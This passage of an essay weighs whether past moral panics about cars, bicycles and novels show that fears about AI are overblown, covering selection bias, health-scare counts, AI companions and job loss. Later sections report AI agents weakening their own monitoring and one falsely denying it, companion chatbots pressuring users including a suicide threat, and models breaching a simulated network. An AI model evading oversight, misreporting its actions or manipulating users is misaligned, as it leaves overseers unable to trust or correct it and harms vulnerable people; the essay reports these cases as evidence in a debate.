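Feifer stated the strong version of the argument in the same interview, saying "if they were wrong then, today's people are likely wrong, too." He was talking about technology in general, three years before ChatGPT. He had been more careful in the Washington Post, writing that the fears of the day might prove justified but that such warnings had a poor track record.

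The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen brought the argument to a much larger audience in his essay *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), which lists cars among the technologies that set off moral panics. He credits Pessimists Archive with making the pattern "vividly clear", in a passage the project reprints among its endorsements, and adds that the present panic is not even the first about AI. He concedes that a moral panic can grow out of a legitimate concern, which by itself would commit him only to the weak version. He also dismisses extinction mainly on other grounds, arguing that AI is not alive and so has no motive to kill anybody. But he calls the fear of AI a panic from the start, and a reader who accepts that word has already accepted most of the strong conclusion.

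Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded Google's deep learning team, was more direct in November 2023. He praised the site for documenting alarm over electricity, bicycles, elevators and radio. He then jokingly made the strong version of the argument, wondering whether statements about human extinction would appear there too once the current wave of alarm "dies down".

More recent writers have tended to be gentler. In *We've Been Here Before*, a post on an NHS analysis team's blog, Komninou (2026) borrows the project's clippings about Wiener, desktop publishing and the pace of life in 1926. She gives the weak version of the argument in its most generous form, saying that none of the people who worried were unreasonable and that their resistance forced developers and institutions to take human costs seriously.

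Transformer's *History suggests the AI backlash will fail* draws a different conclusion from similar cases. It describes a Venetian monk who attacked the printing press in the 1470s and the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s. Both lost, and the article predicts that opponents of AI will probably lose the political fight too. But the Luddites were right that the machines threatened their living, and wages stagnated for decades while profits rose.

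### The case for the argument

The best evidence for the argument is how alike the complaints are. In 1852 a doctor reported that a woman had gone incurably insane from reading novels. In 1896 another doctor warned that cycling could displace the womb, and in 1904 the fear was that motorists would go insane. Novels, bicycles and cars have little in common, so the similarity probably comes from the people who worried about them.

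If people sound the alarm about nearly every new technology, an alarm carries little information. Suppose, with invented figures, that they do so for 95 per cent of dangerous technologies and 90 per cent of harmless ones. Someone who had given a new technology a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous should raise that to only about 10.5 per cent on hearing the alarm. A reader may therefore reasonably give the outcry little weight and look for other evidence, which is the weak version of the argument. But the outcry isn't evidence that the technology is safe, so the strong version needs other support.

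Amy Orben, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge, explains the pattern in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020). She cites a 1941 study in which the paediatrician Mary Preston concluded that more than half of the children she examined were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and at the cinema. In Orben's cycle, a new technology becomes popular, usually with the young, and adults grow worried. Politicians come under pressure to act and turn to scientists for answers. The scientists have no theory from the last technology to build on, so they start again with the same basic questions. Before they have good answers, a newer technology arrives and public attention moves to it.

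Orben complains that research of this kind comes too late to guide anyone, but she does not conclude that the fears were false. By her account, many of the old questions about radio and television were never answered, while the strong version of the argument requires the fears to have been false alarms.

Anslow and Feifer are also right that alarm can serve business interests. Feifer's favourite example is a hat seller who was losing trade to cycling caps and in 1896 wanted the law to make every cyclist buy two felt hats a year. Dairy farmers campaigned against margarine, and a gas company's superintendent called hydroelectric power "suicidal folly" in 1938. Andreessen makes a similar charge about AI, that some company heads want regulation because it would shut out smaller competitors. He has an interest too, since he invests in technology companies. Motives are a reason to check a claim,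 but they don't show whether it is true. The project's newsletter made much the same point in 2021, when Facebook disputed a theory linking social media to youth suicide. It said the company's denial did not make the theory "any truer or less true".

Overreaction also does harm, even when the danger is real, because a real danger can still lead to a bad law. Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024) make this argument about AI in *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, a paper from the Abundance Institute. They say that calling a reaction a "technopanic" does not mean the technology is harmless, and that algorithms can pose real threats. They worry that talk of extinction draws attention away from those threats and pushes politicians towards rules that would stop useful inventions. Their leading example is Yudkowsky's call in 2023 for a worldwide halt to large AI training runs, with airstrikes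 on rogue data centres if necessary. Whether that is an overreaction depends on how likely extinction is, which they cannot learn from the history of technopanics.

In the podcast, Feifer's example for cars is Britain's Red Flag Act of 1865. It limited self-propelled vehicles to four miles an hour in the country and two in town, and required a man to walk 60 yards ahead with a red flag. Parliament had heavy steam engines in mind, as Feifer acknowledges, but the law also held back the lighter cars that came later. In 1895 a policeman ticketed the inventor John Henry Knight for driving his car, which could do eight miles an hour, through Farnham without a licence or a flagman.

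## Objections to the comparison, and the replies

Most critics of the comparison accept that the old newspaper clippings are genuine, but they doubt that anyone can estimate how often alarms are false by collecting only the false ones.

### Selection bias

At the Munk Debate on AI, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, referred to Pessimists Archive. He recalled that people had once thought train passengers would be unable to breathe at 50 kilometres an hour, and said every technological change had drawn similar complaints. *AI risk and survivorship bias*, a post on the forum LessWrong, answers that technologies appear on such lists because they turned out to be safe. Airships are missing because the people who thought them too dangerous for mass transport were right. The post calls this survivorship bias, a form of selection bias, which means drawing a general conclusion from cases chosen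 in a way that favours it.

A hypothetical example shows how far off a reader could be. Suppose that people issued 100 warnings about new technologies and 20 were right. An archive prints 40 of the 80 wrong ones and none of the right ones. All 40 warnings its reader sees were wrong, so by Laplace's rule the reader would give the next warning a 1 in 42 chance of being right, or about 2 per cent. The true rate is 20 per cent. The archive could have printed the same 40 clippings if 60 of the 100 warnings had been right, so its reader cannot work out the rate from them.

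People who compile lists of past panics can be selective in their quotations as well as their cases. *Raging Against the Machine*, an episode of the podcast Historical Blindness by a college writing teacher, checks several popular quotations against their sources. Martin Luther called the multitude of books a great evil, but he was complaining about vain and greedy authors, and elsewhere he called printing God's greatest gift.

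A warning with only a one-in-five chance of being right can still be worth acting on, depending on what the precaution costs and how bad the harm would be. Suppose 20 of 100 warnings are right, each precaution costs $1 million, and each correct warning allows us to prevent $10 million in harm. Acting on all 100 then costs $100 million and prevents $200 million in harm, although 80 of the precautions are wasted. If each harm is only $3 million, the same policy prevents $60 million in harm and isn't worth it. The policy breaks even when each harm is five times the cost of the precaution.

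American weather forecasters work with similar odds. According to *False alarms and close calls*, a paper on weather warnings, 76 per cent of tornado warnings in 2003 were false alarms, and the National Weather Service's goal for 2010 was only to reduce that to 70 per cent. People still have good reason to go to the cellar when they hear a warning. But an hour in the cellar is a small sacrifice, while halting AI research for years could be a large one. The size of a harm also can't make up for a lack of evidence, because otherwise anyone could win the argument by naming a bigger disaster.

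Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, says that anyone who uses past panics as a rule of thumb for judging new fears must first show that such panics are more common than dangers people ignored, such as tobacco and leaded petrol. He admits that his own side also argues from single cases. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, for example, likes to point out that Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear chain reactions less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how to produce one. Alexander doubts that anyone could count all the cases on both sides, and he thinks that more than 90 per cent of public argument would disappear if people had to do so before they spoke.

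Anslow could fairly reply that disasters get inquiries and memorials, while people soon forget a panic that came to nothing. A collection of forgotten panics may therefore correct a bias in what we remember. That supports the weak version of his argument, but supporting the strong version would require knowing how often such fears prove unfounded.

### Attempts at a full count

Nobody seems to have compiled a full list of right and wrong warnings about technology, but researchers have tried to do so for health scares. Allan Mazur, of Syracuse University, examined 31 warnings from 1948 to 1971 about subjects such as fluoridation, DDT and birth control pills. With decades of hindsight, he judged 18 of them (58 per cent) valid and 13 mistaken, according to *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a notice of his book from its publisher, Resources for the Future. He took the cases from an earlier researcher's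 list of public controversies, so they exclude dangers that nobody noticed and scares too silly to become controversial.

In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter in a European Environment Agency report, Hansen and Tickner collected 88 cases that critics of regulation had called false alarms. They found that only four were false alarms, including saccharin and the American swine flu campaign of 1976. About a third of the 88 were real risks, and in another third the science was still unsettled. False alarms can also do serious harm, as the swine flu campaign did when its mass vaccination led to some deaths.

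The count of four out of 88 is weaker evidence against the sceptics than it seems, because the result depends heavily on how a false alarm was defined. A case counted only if regulators had acted and later science gave at least "high confidence" that the risk did not exist. Hansen and Tickner left out the supposed link between the MMR vaccine and autism because no regulator had acted on it, although most people would call it a clear false alarm. The Scientific Alliance similarly objects, in an article on Cambridge Network, that the confidence threshold is a subjective judgement. The 88 cases also can't show how often warnings in general are false, because all of them were already alleged to be false alarms.

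Neither study covers fears about morals or family life. *marcel2's quick takes*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposed paying a researcher to build a dataset of past predictions of doom from new technology, after marcel2 asked around and found none. The dataset would record whether several people working on the technology thought it could be very bad for society. This would be useful because it would distinguish Wiener's case from that of the man with the felt hats.

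### The car as an example

Cars did kill people in large numbers, and parents did lose control of courtship, so the car is an awkward example of a false alarm. Early critics also had grievances that later accounts leave out. Ladd's *Autophobia*, a history of hostility to cars, describes country people complaining of noise, slaughtered chickens, and dust that settled on their homes and gardens. Better road surfaces eventually solved the dust problem, and compulsory mufflers removed much of the noise.

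Ladd also found an early use of the argument that Pessimists Archive now makes. In 1906 a German observer dismissed people who wanted the government to restrain motorists, saying they were the same people who had opposed gas lighting and petitioned the King of Prussia against a railway. The German parliament was already discussing road deaths that year. The observer was therefore using the argument from past panics against people who were right about the danger.

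Optimists made mistakes about cars as well. In 1922 Royal Copeland, New York City's health commissioner, said that steering a car was better exercise than walking. A collection of such remarks would prove little about whether to trust later optimists, just as the existing collection of mistaken warnings about cars proves little about whether to trust later warnings.

A defender of the comparison can accept all of this and say it helps his case. People went ahead with cars, found their faults and fixed many of them. Markey-Towler (2018), in *Doomsaying about new technology helps make it better*, argues that sharp criticism helps technologies improve. A commenter on the LessWrong post gives the example of engine fires, where in the worst case "you burn down Chicago," and which engineers reduced by patient trial and error.

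This is a good reply for any harm that people can see, survive and correct. The same commenter acknowledges that it would fail for an AI system that could overpower people before they could react, and then describes what someone would have to show to justify believing in such a system. The remaining disagreement is about whether people would have time to try again after AI's worst failures, and the history of the car has no bearing on that.

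### When values change

Most people now don't regret that dating replaced calling. But hardly anyone alive has received a caller in the parlour, and people who grow up with a custom assess it by standards it helped to form. Their contentment may show that the judge's values fell out of favour rather than that his predictions were wrong.

algon33, in *The doomers were right*, applies this idea to the usual list of silly fears. Coffee houses really were breeding grounds for revolution, as the kings who disliked them had said. People recite less poetry than they did, sing together less and let their children roam less. The essay is too quick in places, as when it states that television and the internet destroyed people's ability to read complex works, which is far from settled. Its general point holds, though: a prediction can come true in every detail and look foolish later because nobody minds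 any more.

Taken too far, the argument would imply that no change in manners could be an improvement. A father who objected to his daughter choosing her own husband could say that she approved only because she had been corrupted. Later generations also know things earlier ones could not, including what it is like to live with the new custom. It seems fairer to look first for harms that both generations would recognise, such as unwanted pregnancies.

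Human extinction is also a harm by either standard, and no one would survive to get used to it. The argument from changed values matters much more for worries about how people will live alongside AI.

### AI companions

An AI companion is a chatbot that people use for friendship, romance or role-play. Worries about what these programs will do to young people's relationships are the closest match to the Muncie judge's, because both concern the young, intimacy, and a place parents can't see into. Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions*, which announced a 2025 survey by the American children's advocacy group, warned that without regulation the programs could shape how "an entire generation approaches relationships", a warning that a columnist in 1925 could have given about the closed car.

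The evidence on AI companions is better than the judge's because researchers have asked ordinary teenagers, not only those in trouble. In the Common Sense survey, 80 per cent said they put human friendships first, and about half distrusted what companions told them. But a third had felt uncomfortable about something a companion had said or done (Alabama Public Radio, 2025), and 31 per cent found the conversations at least as satisfying as talking with friends (CBS News).

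Estimates of how common the habit is depend on the survey question. Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026) found that 16 per cent of American teenagers had used chatbots for casual conversation. Pew's figure for emotional support or advice was about 12 per cent (Silberling, *About 12% of U.S. teens turn to AI for emotional support*, 2026). Common Sense's number is much higher, probably because its definition was broader and included role-play with characters from films and games.

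In a 2026 Gallup survey of more than 16,000 young people around the world, about 93 per cent had at least one strong friendship in person and 33 per cent had an AI companion, according to a 404 Media report quoted in Slashdot's *New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026). At least 26 per cent must therefore have had both, so most young people with a companion still have human friends. The survey can't show whether those friendships are weaker than they would have been without the companions, or whether lonely people seek out companions.

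AI companions differ from cars in how their makers profit. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Hiniker (2026) used diaries and interviews to study 16 young adults in romantic relationships with AI companions. The products encouraged users to keep talking and sent messages claiming to need their care. One companion sent a suicide threat when its user suggested ending the relationship. Hiniker attributes this behavior to companies that profit when users invest in the relationship. A car maker made its money from the sale and gained nothing when a couple spent longer in the car.

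The study can't show how common this is, because it covers only sixteen people already in such relationships. The juvenile court figure, based on thirty girls, had a similar limitation. Unlike that figure, though, the study identifies a way the product itself might cause harm.

Worried adults may also be looking at the wrong risk. In ConnectSafely's *They Built What?!*, the writer admits that his 1994 guide to child safety online concentrated on dangers that proved rare and left out cyberbullying and mental health. Parents also can't supervise AI use they never discuss, whereas parents in Muncie at least knew when the car was gone. Common Sense Media (2026) surveyed 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 and found that more than four in ten had never had a parent or guardian talk to them about AI safety.

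### Jobs, misuse and loss of control

Anslow's history is most relevant to fears of job loss, because the old and new claims are nearly the same. People have wrongly predicted for a century that machines would leave most people without work, which is a reason to doubt the same prediction about AI. But displaced workers found other work that machines couldn't do, so the record is a good guide only while enough of that work remains. Researchers can use employment statistics to track whether it does.

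Fears of misuse depend on what AI systems can do, which researchers can measure before anyone is hurt. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that the two OpenAI models had broken into a simulated company network without help in every completed run. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, the network had no active defenders, and a setup error had given the models extra access at the start. The test therefore doesn't show that a criminal could do the same to a well-defended bank, but it is much more direct evidence of danger than a 1904 theory about motorists going insane.

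Some of the evidence about loss of control comes from AI developers. By mid-October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026). ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two of the company's reports, in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the systems that monitored them. One agent then falsely denied having done so. OpenAI said the cause might be "benign" over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation.

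OpenAI's cases, like the Muncie court's nineteen, come without a count of the occasions on which nothing went wrong, so they can't show how often the behaviour occurs. But the OpenAI reports address a different question, whether an agent will ever act against its overseers without anyone asking it to, and a few well-documented cases are enough to settle that. Showing that such behaviour would end in catastrophe requires further assumptions about how capable the agents become and how well people can contain them.

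The car industry of the 1920s played down the danger of its product, while some AI developers publicise theirs. A reader commenting on Astral Codex Ten thinks the comparison fails on this point. The reader says high-status people who understand little about a subject often start moral panics, but that this doesn't explain why the leading computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio are worried. Another reader thinks sceptics rely on a rule of thumb that most threats come to nothing when the people announcing them stand to gain from being believed. That rule may apply to a company whose warnings also advertise how powerful its product is, but it's harder to apply to a company admitting that its own agents switched off its safeguards.

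### False alarms from experts

Experts have been wrong too. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) collects alarms from people better placed than an Indiana judge. Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister, said in a 1932 debate that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, mainly through air attack. In 1950 the physicist Leo Szilard popularised the idea of a cobalt bomb, which would spread long-lasting radiation. The zoologist Paul Ehrlich forecast mass starvation in the 1970s, and *The Limits to Growth* (1972) predicted that industry would run out of materials and poison the world.

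These predictions failed in different ways. Ehrlich was wrong. Baldwin was right that bombers would wreck cities but wrong about how much would survive. Szilard's fear was never tested because nobody built a cobalt bomb, though Palladium argues that the weather would have spread the fallout too unevenly to cover the globe. Palladium itself says that most wealthy countries made industry clean up its pollution during the 1970s, so the pollution prediction looks more like a warning people acted on than a false alarm.

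Any list of past forecasts of human extinction can contain only failures, because no one would survive to record a correct one. The record is more informative about lesser catastrophes, which leave survivors.

AI researchers have also been poor at predicting when advances will arrive. Boys Who Cried AI, an unsigned online catalogue, lists 37 forecasts, starting in 1958, of when human-level AI or mass unemployment would arrive. Some have deadlines that have not yet passed, and the catalogue is selective in the same way as Pessimists Archive. An error about when a technology will arrive is also little evidence of whether it will be safe.

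Expert warnings still deserve some weight. In Mazur's 31 cases, warnings from ordinary research at recognised scientific institutions were more often true than those from government agents or citizens' groups. Warnings were also more often true when they came alone than when the news was already full of other scares. AI warnings do well on the first test but badly on the second. Rachel Carson's warning about DDT, which did much to start the environmental movement, would have failed both tests.

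*Memetic Judo #1*, a post about failed doomsday prophets, treats their record as a valid but weak argument, suitable for people who know nothing else about the subject. Palladium doesn't really disagree, since it says that readers should evaluate each prediction's own reasoning separately from the trend.

### What a fair comparison would require

A fair comparison would begin with a claim specific enough to check, such as "more girls will become pregnant before marriage" rather than "cars will ruin the family." Pessimists Archive is right to press AI's critics on this. An item in its newsletter says that anyone predicting catastrophe should name the latest date by which they would admit to being wrong. One quiet decade can't refute someone who gives a 10 per cent chance of disaster, but that person can still say which test results would raise or lower the figure. People who expect no disaster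 should also have to say which results would change their view.

The comparison would also need to explain how the technology would produce the harm. In a post reproduced in The Daily Beast's *The Social Media Panicmongers Have Pivoted to AI*, Pessimists Archive says that people who ask how a technology is different this time must also ask how it is the same. That rule is good if the similarity lies in how the harm would happen. A complaint about a parked car can sound like one about a program that messages its user all night, even though the two would cause harm in different ways.

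We then have to judge old warnings by the evidence people had when they gave them. Someone who was wrong about saccharin after careful animal tests may be a better example to follow than someone who guessed right about leaded petrol for a bad reason. The judge had thirty cases and no earlier figures for comparison, which was enough to suspect something about where young people went but far too little to forecast what would happen to the family.

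It is hardest to know what would have happened if nobody had responded. Programmers spent years repairing the Y2K bug, a fault in how computers stored dates, and when little went wrong in January 2000, many people concluded that the alarm had been unjustified. Readers of Astral Codex Ten still argue about it. One of them had expected serious damage because he estimated that half of small businesses had done nothing to prepare. He still can't explain why so little happened to them.

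AI companions may allow a better test. Character.AI, the most popular companion platform among teenagers, banned open-ended chat for minors in November 2025 after lawsuits alleging links to teen suicides, according to a presentation by Michael Robb of Common Sense Media. Researchers could compare teenagers who lost access with similar teenagers who used other services, if they could find enough who lost access and didn't switch to another service.
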